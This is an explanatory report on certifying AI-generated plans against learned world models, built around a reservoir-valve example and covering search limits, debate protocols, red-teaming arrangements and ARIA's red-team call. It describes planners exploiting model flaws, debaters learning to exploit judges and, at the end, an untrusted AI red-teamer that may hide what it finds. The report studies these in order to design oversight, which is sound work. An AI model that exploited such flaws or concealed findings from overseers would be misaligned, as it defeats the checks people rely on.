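A more basic limitation for certification is that the check compares the model's prediction with the plan and never with the world. In the reservoir model, 4 units of rain arrive in an hour and the level stays at 94, so 4 units must have left through the valve, as the AI commanded. The mismatch is zero and the plan passes, even though the real valve sticks. The check can catch predictions that don't fit the actions, but not a mechanism missing from both the model and the data.

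### Limiting the search

The simplest way to reduce exploitation is to search less. If the reservoir AI compared only 100 plans, the chance of meeting a flawed one would fall from 99.995 to about 10 per cent, but the AI would have to settle for the best of 100 plans instead of 10,000. Choosing where to stop also requires testing plans against a reference. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point using separate problems. The table compares the success of the planner's final plan under this and other remedies.

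| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, 30 iterations | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

A more principled way to limit the search is a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of plans drawn from some trusted source, rather than taking the best plan. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, presented it in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a score which leaves out something people care about. If a random plan from the source is flawed with probability $p$, the chosen plan is flawed with probability at most $p/q$, however highly the flawed plans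 score.

In the reservoir, about 10 of the 10,000 candidates are flawed, and all of them rank at the top. If the AI picks at random from the best tenth, it has a 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent, chance of choosing a flawed plan. The chance rises to 10 per cent if it picks from the best hundredth, and to 100 per cent if it picks from the best ten plans. Keeping the risk at 1 per cent means that the AI typically delivers a plan of middling quality within the top tenth. The protection also depends entirely on the source of the candidates. Here they are variations on the operators' schedules, few of which move the valve often. If the AI drew them evenly from all $11^{24}$ schedules, nearly all would contain an hour with more than six movements, and the bound would be useless.

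### Penalising unfamiliar actions

A different approach lets the planner search as long as it likes but makes unfamiliar territory unattractive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, gives the general formula

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ measures the model's uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the planner should be. The usual measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. MOPO, a widely cited method, works this way. A similar method, MOReL, discourages policies from entering uncertain regions, as *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) explains.

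According to *WOMBET* (2026), a planner that maximises the penalised reward also maximises a lower limit on its true reward, provided that $u$ is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance between the model's prediction and reality. That distance is the one-step error in Dann and colleagues' bound, so the guarantee requires a known upper limit on the model's error everywhere. Disagreement among models doesn't provide that limit. Five models of the reservoir fitted to the operators' records would all represent the valve as working, so their predictions for eight movements would agree and the penalty would be zero.

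Disagreement between models can also fail to reveal errors. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the latent model used by Dreamer, a family of learning agents. During long predictions, the predicted states drifted towards regions that the training data covered well. The models then agreed more, even as their predictions moved further from the true dynamics.

At the reservoir, a penalty based on the records would work better than one based on disagreement. Let $u$ be the number of valve movements in an hour beyond the two that the records contain, and suppose the plan with eight movements looks 3 cost units better than the plan with one. For the plan with eight, $u = 6$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.5 makes the AI avoid it. But a plan with four movements, which the real valve can handle, would then be penalized by more than 1 unit. If its true advantage is 0.9,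 the AI rejects it unnecessarily.

Experiments show the same trade-off. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports using penalties of different strengths to train a controller for a four-legged robot inside a learned model. A stronger penalty brought the predicted reward closer to the reward in a separate simulation, but lowered the reward the controller could achieve in the model.

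The cruder method of forbidding unfamiliar actions can fail because a harmful plan may consist entirely of familiar ones. Keeping every action within the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent, but the rate on Cube stayed at 16 per cent because only 3 per cent of the actions had been outside the range. The restriction also reduced success slightly on Cube and by 7 points on TwoRoom, as the table shows. In the reservoir, the operators might have made each of the eight valve movements hundreds of times, but never all eight within an hour, so a limit has to apply to the combination.

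A penalty is weaker than a rule in the specification, such as the limit of two movements an hour, because a large enough predicted gain can outweigh the penalty. The verifier rejects a third movement within the hour, however large the predicted gain.

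## Settling whether a reported error is real

A red-teamer reports that under a certified plan, eight valve adjustments in hour 15 will jam the valve and the water will reach 102, not the 94 that the reservoir model predicts. The engineers doubt this because no valve at the plant has ever stuck. The verifier has already accepted the plan, so it can't settle the disagreement, and someone has to look for evidence.

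| Evidence | Rough cost at the reservoir | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operators' records | A few hours of reading | They contain no hour with more than two movements |
| A test of the whole reservoir | A day of operation, and perhaps a flood | It may cause the harm in question |
| A bench test of a valve | An afternoon and a spare valve | The valve on the bench may differ from the one in the dam |
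| A more detailed simulator | Seconds per run, after months of building it | It may share the model's mistake |
| Expert opinion | A phone call | The expert may never have seen the situation either |

Records can be misleading even about actions they contain. Suppose the operators adjusted the valve mostly when it rained. Hours with two movements would then tend to end with more water than hours with none because of the rain, and a model fitted to the records might predict that moving the valve raises the level. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the general point that predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A single maintenance log from another plant with the same valve could settle the valve's effect when ten years of this plant's data cannot.

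Testing the whole reservoir has an advantage over all the other methods because it includes mechanisms nobody has thought of, whereas a bench test includes only the part someone already suspects. Expert opinion is hardest to assess when it is most needed, and experts can be wrong, as the plant's own engineers are about the valve.

### Scenarios too dangerous to try

The operators can often test the suspected mechanism without the hazard, for instance by making the eight movements on a dry day when the water is low. If the valve sticks, the engineers were wrong. If it doesn't, the red-teamer can reply that a full reservoir presses harder on the valve, and they will need another test, perhaps on a bench that applies the full pressure.

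Some claims can't be tested safely or in time. Nobody can stage a real emergency to see whether a flight crew will ignore an alert, or wait years to see whether farmers upstream change their drainage. The plant then has to decide without knowing whether the report is right. In the previous section's example, the plan with eight movements looked 3 cost units better than the plan with one. If a flood adds 10,000 cost units, forbidding the eight-movement plan is the better choice whenever the report has more than a 3 in 10,000 chance of being right.

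If the plant applied this rule to every untestable claim, a red-teamer could veto any plan by inventing a reason to fear it. It would be sensible to require that each claim at least name a mechanism, and to pay red-teamers only for confirmed errors.

### Narrowing the dispute to one hour

One harmless step in a dangerous scenario is often enough to settle whether a reported error is real. The engineers and the red-teamer each have a prediction for the whole day. Their predictions agree on the level at the start and disagree at the end, so there must be at least one hour that begins with agreement and ends with disagreement. A judge can find such an hour by asking both sides for the level at the middle of the disputed stretch. If they agree there, the judge continues with the second half, and otherwise with the first, until only one hour is left.

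Suppose the water stands at 94 from noon. The red-teamer predicts that the valve jams early in hour 15 and that the operators free it two hours later.

| Question: level at the end of hour | Engineers | Red-teamer | Hours still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94 | 94 | 13 to 24 |
| 18 | 94 | 102 | 13 to 18 |
| 15 | 94 | 98 | 13 to 15 |
| 13 | 94 | 94 | 14 and 15 |
| 14 | 94 | 94 | 15 |

The disputed stretch shrinks from 24 hours to 12, 6, 3, 2 and then 1, so five questions are always enough. Each extra question doubles the length of prediction the judge can handle. A year divided into seconds has about 31.5 million steps and needs only 25 questions.

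Both sides accept that 4 units of rain arrive in hour 15 and that any water that doesn't leave stays in the reservoir. They disagree only about whether the valve responds to a seventh command within the hour. An engineer can therefore test this without risking a flood, by mounting a spare valve on a bench and moving it eight times. If it jams on the seventh movement, the engineers' prediction is wrong.

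The jam doesn't yet prove that the plan causes a flood. If the valve stayed shut for only half an hour, 2 extra units would collect and the level would end at 96, which would be a misprediction but not a false-safe error. The two sides swap roles to establish the flood. The red-teamer defends a list of hourly levels that passes 100, and the engineers look for a wrong step in it. If they object to hour 16, the judge needs to find out how long the operators take to free a stuck valve.

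### What the halving requires

The method fails if the intermediate states that both sides accept leave out something important. Suppose the valve sticks on its thirtieth movement of the day, regardless of how many it makes in an hour. By the end of hour 14 it has moved 23 times, but both sides agree only that the level is 94. The judge then tests only hour 15, using a fresh valve. The valve passes the bench test, and the engineers win although they are wrong. If the agreed state had included the movement count, the test would have started with a valve that had already moved 23 times. The red-teamer must therefore be free to add variables that the model lacks.

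The final step must also be testable on its own. An engineer can remove a valve from a dam and test it, but no single hour of observation can show how farmers react to years of reliable flood control.

A single test is less conclusive when the failure happens by chance. If the valve sticks half the time under these conditions, one bench test will miss the fault half the time, and five tests will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. Rare failures take far more testing. Suppose the valve's chance of sticking in any hour is 1 in 2,500 in the model, as in the earlier probabilistic version, but 1 in 500 according to the red-teamer. The daily chance of sticking would then be almost 5 per cent instead of just under 1 per cent. In 5,000 hours of bench testing, we would expect about 2 failures if the model is right and about 10 if the red-teamer is. A rule that rejects the model after six or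 more failures would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time in the first case and 7 per cent in the second. With ten valves running day and night, this test takes three weeks.

### Doubly efficient debate

Computer scientists have studied such procedures as a way to supervise AI systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who is less capable than either. Their proofs assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves results for an honest debater with realistic limits on computing power.

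Their basic protocol is the halving procedure. One side states the situation at the midpoint, the other chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until one step remains, which the judge checks. For a computation that takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ units of memory, the honest side needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps, not much more than the computation itself, and the judge needs on the order of $S \log T$. The judge also consults an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions, a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

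The oracle in the paper usually represents human judgement, but it can also represent sensor observations, so a bench test qualifies. A prediction covering a year would then need the same small number of tests as one covering a day.

In another version, one side writes out every step and the other points to an error. The reservoir's certificate already has this form, because it lists a limit for each hour, and the red-teamer could have pointed to hour 15. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the debate is about a calculation made of $s$ elementary logical operations, it is enough for the judge to read $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which cover the location of the alleged error, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

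When the outcome involves chance, one side states a probability for each step. Both sides contribute to a random number, so neither can rig it, and use it to draw the step's outcome. If a stated probability looks wrong, the other side stops the process, and the judge samples that one step many times. The number of samples depends on a constant $K$, which limits how much the final probability can change when the probabilities of single steps change:

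$$\text{change in the final probability} \;<\; K \times \text{largest change at any single step}.$$

The judge's work grows with $K^2$, and the theorem saves effort only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. This is a problem for hazards that can occur at any time. If the valve may stick in any of 24 hours, an error of 0.001 in the hourly probability adds up to almost 0.024 over the day, so $K$ is about 24, while $\sqrt{24}$ is about 5. The theorem then guarantees no saving over checking all the steps.

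The guarantees also assume that the debaters can accurately predict the oracle's answers and that a person with enough time could have checked the entire argument. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens if the oracle is sometimes wrong, as a bench test with the wrong valve would be. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate may be unrealistic because it needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. Equal ability matters less in the 2023 protocol, where the honest side can beat a much stronger opponent, but the objection about truthfulness applies to any form of debate. If the engineers and the red-teamer both believe that the valve works, neither disputes hour 15 and the judge never tests it.

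### When no single step can be shown wrong

An argument can be wrong even though nobody can find the faulty step. In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a large number $x$ is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. The dishonest debater divides the numbers below $x$ into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that $x$ is not prime. But to win, they have to say which range contains a factor, and factoring such a number is so hard that much of modern encryption relies on it. Whatever range they choose, the dishonest debater divides it again. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments without anyone designing it.

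Measurement error can cause a similar problem when the dispute is about the physical system. Suppose the valve is worn and releases 3.3 units an hour instead of 4. Over ten hours of rain, the level rises from 94 to 101. The gauge is accurate to within 1 unit, so two readings can misstate a change by up to 2 units, and a one-hour test can't reliably reveal an error of 0.7. The engineers could therefore defend the model's prediction for each hour and still be wrong about the total change over ten hours.

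Here the judge should stop halving before the disputed stretch becomes too short to measure. If two readings differ by more than 2 units, the level has changed, and a change of more than 4 units always produces such a difference. Six hours are enough, because the error reaches 4.2 units by then, and the operators can run the test with the water low. This works because the errors add up in one direction. In the primes example, testing a longer range is no easier than testing a shorter one.

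Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* divides the claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that subclaim until the judge can check what is left. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's errors, but only if it names their direction correctly.

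If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1 per cent chance of being false. The prover can't do better than pick one at random. That subclaim is probably true, in which case the estimate was off by only 1 percentage point and the prover gets almost no reward.

The paper proves two things about this protocol. An honest prover can be sure of a positive expected score if it can answer all the subclaims and the argument is *stable*. And an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average score low, whether or not the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$,

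$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a critic has to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$. One wrong step ruins a 24-step proof, so $\rho = 24$. The stability of the claim that the reservoir won't flood depends on the water level. With the water at 98, one stuck hour out of the ten rainy ones causes a flood, so $\rho = 10$. At 94 it takes two stuck hours, so $\rho = 5$, and at 90 it takes three, so $\rho$ is about 3.3. A larger safety margin therefore also makes a safety claim easier to judge.

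The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is the right way to err when certifying safety. But its guarantee holds on average over many questions, and a rare false-safe error could be one of the exceptions. The main theorem in the paper's first version was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops the stability condition further.

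Chen and colleagues use a similar kind of slack to avoid debate altogether. If a conclusion would still hold with a few wrong answers, a judge facing a single untrusted AI can check a random sample of the answers. If the plan holds the water at 78, a flood would need six stuck hours out of ten, and testing three random hours would miss all six only 3 per cent of the time. At 94, a flood would need only two stuck hours, and testing five random hours would miss both 22 per cent of the time. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-AI method can avoid this in general.

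### Experiments on debate

The theorems assume a judge who can check the last step. In most experiments the judge has only the arguments, so the results are more informative about expert opinion than about bench tests.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI adviser, who argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

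People who had read a debate did only a little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Groups of judges who took a weighted vote were right 65.3 per cent of the time. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall may be due to chance.

An earlier human study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a gain of 6.9 per cent from debate on claims about COVID-19 and a loss of 1.3 per cent with a single adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many mistakes by human judges arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A plant that has to rely on expert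 opinion should therefore ask at least two experts and have one argue against the other.

Debate seems to help more when the judge can check what the critic says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge verified the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. These judges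 also accepted wrong solutions, the mistake that matters most for certification, 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. This suggests that a red-teamer's report should contain one specific, checkable objection rather than a long argument. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations.

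Training AI systems to debate may change these results in either direction. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which such training reduced exploitation of flawed rewards, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### What a proof can settle

Some parts of the valve dispute need no debate and no test, because a program can decide them.

| Claim | What settles it |
|---|---|
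| The plan moves the valve eight times in hour 15 | A program that counts |
| If the valve works, the level stays at 94 | A proof checker |
| If the valve stays shut for two hours of rain, the level reaches 102 | A proof checker |
| The valve sticks on the seventh movement | A bench test |
| The valve in the dam behaves like the one on the bench | Inspection, or a test at low water |
| The operators need two hours to free it | Maintenance records, or a drill |

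Checking the "if" statements first makes sense because they take almost no effort to check. If the red-teamer made an arithmetic mistake and the level would peak at 99, the plant can skip the bench test, at least for this plan.

The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate suggests a similar division, in which debaters would have to prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and would debate only the empirical ones. This fits the theory, since mathematical proofs depend on every step and so make unstable arguments, while empirical conclusions often rest on many pieces of evidence. The valve is an exception because the conclusion about hour 15 depends on a single physical fact, so it is better to test that fact than to debate it.

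### Learned simulators as evidence

Engineers increasingly test robots and cars in *generative* world models, neural networks trained on recorded video to produce new video of what would happen next. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that such a model shouldn't count as evidence about a disputed scenario until the model itself has passed tests.

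An ordinary simulator also differs from reality, but engineers built its parts separately and can compare them with physics or recorded data, so they can measure, limit and report the gap. A generative model generates futures for which no recording exists, so Oefinger and colleagues call its gap from reality "immeasurable". Like a model fitted to the operators' records, it is also reliable only for the actions that people took while the data were collected.

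The paper proposes five levels that a generative model should climb in order.

| Level | Evidence required | What the simulator's verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and holds together over time | Nothing |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Nothing yet, though the model does respond to actions |
| L2 | Its makers declare the conditions and the length of time for which it is valid, and it detects and refuses cases outside them | Valid within those limits |
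| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the system under test | Still valid only within the limits, but failures outside them are visible |
| L4 | Success in simulation has predicted success in reality, within the limits | Evidence of safety, within the limits |

Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), against the lower levels, using 400 short scenes. Vista produced the more realistic video by two standard measures. But it carried out the commanded manoeuvre, one of eight, in only 33 per cent of scenes, compared with 54 per cent for Epona and 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Vista's simulated car stayed within 1.8 metres of the commanded path, half the width of an American lane, for an average of 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. Both models pass L1, but neither has been shown to meet L2. Two models are too few to establish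 how often realism and accuracy in following commands diverge, but they show that neither can be used as a measure of the other.

The word "immeasurable" is somewhat too strong. L4 requires a comparison between simulation and reality, so testers can measure the gap wherever they can also run the real system. An ordinary simulator's advantage is that people can inspect its parts, not that it comes with a recording of every crash it predicts. If the valve maker's simulator predicts a jam, an engineer can find the friction equation responsible and test it on a bench. If a generative model shows the valve jamming, or working perfectly, the prediction comes from millions of numbers, none of which represents the valve. The judge can still narrow the dispute to one hour, but then has to test the real valve.

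## Choosing human and institutional red-teamers

A bench test can settle the dispute about the valve, but only after someone suspects a problem there. The plant could ask the engineers who built the model to look for questionable assumptions in it, or it could ask people who know dams and valves, an outside contractor, the regulator's staff, or anyone who wants to compete for a prize.

| Red-teamer | What they know | What they gain or lose | Access they need |
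|---|---|---|---|
| The model's builders | Every equation, and which numbers they guessed | An error means extra work and some embarrassment; a missed one costs them nothing until the flood | None they don't already have |
| Domain experts, such as a valve fitter | How real equipment fails | Usually the same fee either way | Sample plans in plain language, and the site |
| An independent contractor | Methods of attack, and errors seen elsewhere | A name for finding errors, but perhaps no second contract from an annoyed client | The model, the verifier, the records and test equipment |
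| The regulator's team | Accidents and near misses at many plants | Blame if an approved plant floods, little credit for an early catch | The same, plus legal power to demand it |
| The public, through a bounty | Things nobody at the plant would think to ask about | A prize for success, nothing for a careful search that fails | A published model and a way to try plans |

The people who built the model are the cheapest choice and probably the best at finding wrong parameters. They are much worse at finding missing mechanisms, because they didn't think of those mechanisms when they built it. It would make sense to have them write down their doubts about the model before anyone else starts red-teaming it.

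A valve fitter might know at once that eight movements in an hour is too many, but be unable to read the world model's equations. In an early phase of the Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA sought software that would help people review world models and look through sample trajectories, either for spot checks or for fuller red-teaming. The choice of samples matters because a schedule drawn at random from everything the AI may do will almost certainly contain a busy hour, while samples that imitate the operators' records will contain none. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, through which the company seeks knowledge that its own staff may lack.

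A contractor has more practice at attacking systems but depends on its customers. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests AI models privately for their developers, also publishes its own evaluations of such models. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These precautions are sensible, but the claims come from a press release, and some of the companies it rates may still be its customers. At the reservoir, the regulator or an insurer, rather than the plant, could hire the contractor. A flat fee for the search plus a bonus for each confirmed error would reward finding errors and still pay the contractor for a thorough search that found none.

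The regulator's advantage is that it can demand maintenance logs from every plant with the same valve. But its staff may have approved the model, which would give them much the same reason as the builders not to find faults in it.

Bounties can attract many people. Gray Swan claims more than 23,000 red-teamers, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak AI models, or get past their safeguards. People can attack a chatbot from home, but they need physical equipment to test a valve. Suppose a spare valve and a day on a test bench cost an outsider £2,000, and the outsider sees a 1 in 10 chance of finding an error. The attempt is then worth making only if the prize exceeds £20,000. If the plant lends out the valve and the bench, reducing the outsider's cost to £200, the prize only has to exceed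 £2,000.

### ARIA's red-team call

In May 2026 Ammann's programme at ARIA published a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects that included a detailed plan for red-teaming. Three to six teams of builders would each receive about £2.5 to 3.5 million to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A single red team would receive about £2 to 3 million to attack everything they built.

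ARIA wants red-teamers because a proof removes bugs only relative to a specification, and the specification may be incomplete. The *threat model* (what attackers are assumed to be able to do) may also omit real routes of attack, and the trusted computing base may rest on assumptions that fail in use. Most of the bugs in the earlier cases of verified software were of these kinds.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. For six weeks the builders write and verify a component while the red team watches with full viewing access. In the seventh week the red team attacks. It then reports what it tried and what happened, with reproducible evidence for each successful break. In the last week the builders study the report and agree on a new target with ARIA.

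No organisation may serve as both builder and red team. The red team works for ARIA under a service contract, with payments tied to the red-teaming cycles, so builders who dislike a report can't cancel the next report. ARIA also rules out bidders who see the role mainly as advising the builders, and penetration-testing firms with no real interest in formal methods.

Red-teamers who watch a design for six weeks from the start may come to share its assumptions, but watching still seems the right choice because they have so little time to attack. The HACMS attackers had six weeks with the code of a rebuilt quadcopter, whereas ARIA's red team has one week for three to five systems, or between one and two working days each if it attacks them one after another. The programme ends in November 2027, which leaves time for at most eight cycles, and fewer with the planned pauses. Seven cycles with four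 systems each would make 28 attacks, at roughly £70,000 to £110,000 each including preparation.

ARIA planned to start on 1 September 2026, which would put the first attack week in mid-October. The main page of Ammann's programme that month mentioned eight funded cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It included neither results nor the red team's name. On the programme's funding page, ARIA now invites proposals only from builders, so it has probably chosen its attackers. If all eight projects are building teams on the same schedule, the red team would have about five hours for each of them in an attack week.

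### When a week is too short for an experiment

ARIA's schedule suits software because an attacker can try thousands of inputs in an afternoon. A red team at the reservoir could show just as quickly that the valve jams on the seventh movement, but rarer failures take longer to find. The previous section's test of how often a valve sticks by chance needed 5,000 hours on the bench, so a team with one week would need to test 30 valves at once.

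If it has only ten, it gets 1,680 hours of testing and should expect about 0.7 failures if the model is right and about 3.4 if the red-teamer is. The best simple rule is to reject the model after two or more failures. This rule would be wrong about 15 per cent of the time in either case, which is a much higher error rate than with the longer test.

For a physical system, it would be better to separate finding a possible error from testing it. The attack week could end with a claim, a proposed mechanism and the design of an experiment, which can then run for as long as it needs to. Until the result arrives, the verifier can reject the disputed plans under a temporary rule. The red team should also start slow tests while the builders are still working, instead of only watching them. If it suspects in week one that valves wear out, it can have worn valves on the test bench by week seven.

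Physical tests would also require different evidence. Anyone can rerun an attack on a program and get the same result, but a second valve may not jam where the first one did. The red team would therefore have to keep the valve, the recordings and a record of every run, including those in which nothing happened. Someone, probably an operator, also needs the authority to stop a test at a dam. They would have to give written reasons, because otherwise the plant could block any test likely to embarrass it.

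ARIA's builders move to a new target after every cycle, but the red team would have to come back to the reservoir model, because it would stay in use for years while the valve wears and the farmers upstream change their habits.

In a social domain, it may be impossible to schedule an experiment. The farmers upstream may take years to change their drainage, and they may behave differently if they know they are part of a test. The plant could introduce the AI gradually, with extra room in the reservoir, and measure the inflow each season. It could also ask the farmers what they would do. Their answers would be good evidence that the model lacks a mechanism, though only weak evidence about how much water to expect.

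### Separate organisations that make the same mistakes

A separate organisation has less reason to hide an error, but it may still miss what the builders missed. Its hydrologists may have taken the same courses as the builders, and they will read the same records from the plant.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. This works very well if the programs fail independently, because two will then rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed an acceptance test, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs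 and compared the results with those of another program used as the standard.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused shared failures, a tenth of the actual number. Some inputs were harder than others, and different students went wrong on the same ones even though they had not copied from each other.

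The programmers were students and the task was small, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. The experiment may also understate the problem, because a mistake that all 27 programs shared with the standard would have counted as correct. The omission in the reservoir model is a shared mistake of this kind, since everyone at the plant made it.

Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of hiring more teams. Suppose each red team misses 30 per cent of the errors in a model. If the misses are independent, five teams together miss only 0.24 per cent. Suppose instead that a quarter of all errors involve equipment that none of the teams has handled, so every team misses those errors, while their other misses are independent. Each team still misses 30 per cent, but five teams together miss 25 per cent. Hiring one person who has worked with that equipment, such as a valve fitter, would have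 helped more than hiring the four extra teams.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one collection of test results, when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that better models are converging on the same errors.

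*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports still closer agreement, with models that answered wrongly picking the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

That last figure is more encouraging for red-teaming than for voting, although some of the lone correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a correct objection from a single red-teamer is still useful if someone tests it. A plant that uses several AI models should therefore look into each model's objections, not just those that most of them raise.

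Unanimous disagreement with the reference can also mean that the reference is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 test questions, 160 of which every model got wrong. On one of these, all the models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. If the models had guessed at random, typically only about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. In some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed. If several simulators or AI models contradict the reference in the same way, the red-teamer should check the reference too.

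These findings matter for ARIA's design because ARIA expects both builders and attackers to make AI central to their work. If both use the same language model, it may overlook the same gap in a specification twice, even though separate organisations are running it. Choosing the most accurate model on each side wouldn't help, given what Kim and colleagues found. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from attacking software, so nobody knows how large the effect would be. ARIA could cheaply reduce it by having the red team use at least one model from a developer whose models the builders don't use.

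### Publishing a flaw or keeping it quiet

Openness brings in people with different experience, which is the best remedy for shared blind spots, but it also helps anyone who wants to cause a flood. ARIA requires its builders to publish all specifications and proofs, on the grounds that trust depends on third parties being able to inspect the claims and evidence. The builders keep ownership of the software.

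The same rule would reveal more in a physical domain. A proof about the reservoir can't be checked without the world model, so the plant would have to publish how its outlet works and how fast the water rises when the outlet is shut. It could instead show the full model to vetted red-teamers and publish only a simplified version. Fewer people would then search the full model for errors, and the public couldn't find errors in the parts the simplified version leaves out.

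Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and publish later. Vanhoef began notifying makers of Wi-Fi equipment about the key-reinstallation attack in July 2017 and made it public in October. Those makers could fix the flaw with a software update, but replacing the valves in a dozen dams could take years, which is too long to keep a flaw secret from the operators of other plants who need to know about it.

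The certification scheme allows a much faster, partial remedy. On the day the red team reports the jam, the plant can add the limit of two valve movements an hour to the specification, which reduces the risk until the valve is repaired. Only people or systems that can submit plans to the verifier could exploit the flaw this way, but the planning AI is one of them, and it might read a published report. The plant and every other plant with the same valve should therefore add this limit before anyone publishes.

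Some flaws have no such quick remedy. If every plan can cause the harm, a rule that prevents the harm would shut the plant down. In that case the red team could report the details to the regulator and publish only that it has found a serious error in the model of the outlet. This tells people living downstream that the certificate is in doubt without giving a saboteur much useful detail.

Secrecy also helps a plant operator who wants to avoid paying for repairs. The contract should therefore set a deadline for publishing the findings, and only the regulator, not the plant operator or the model's builders, should be able to postpone it.

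## Using AI red-teamers that may hide what they find

Contracts and publication deadlines work only if red-teamers hand over what they find, and an untrusted AI may not. If it reports that eight movements in an hour will jam the reservoir's valve, an engineer can test that on a bench without having to trust the AI. But if it reports that it searched the whole model and found nothing, the engineer has no specific claim to test. The model may be sound, or the AI may have searched badly or found the jam and not reported it.

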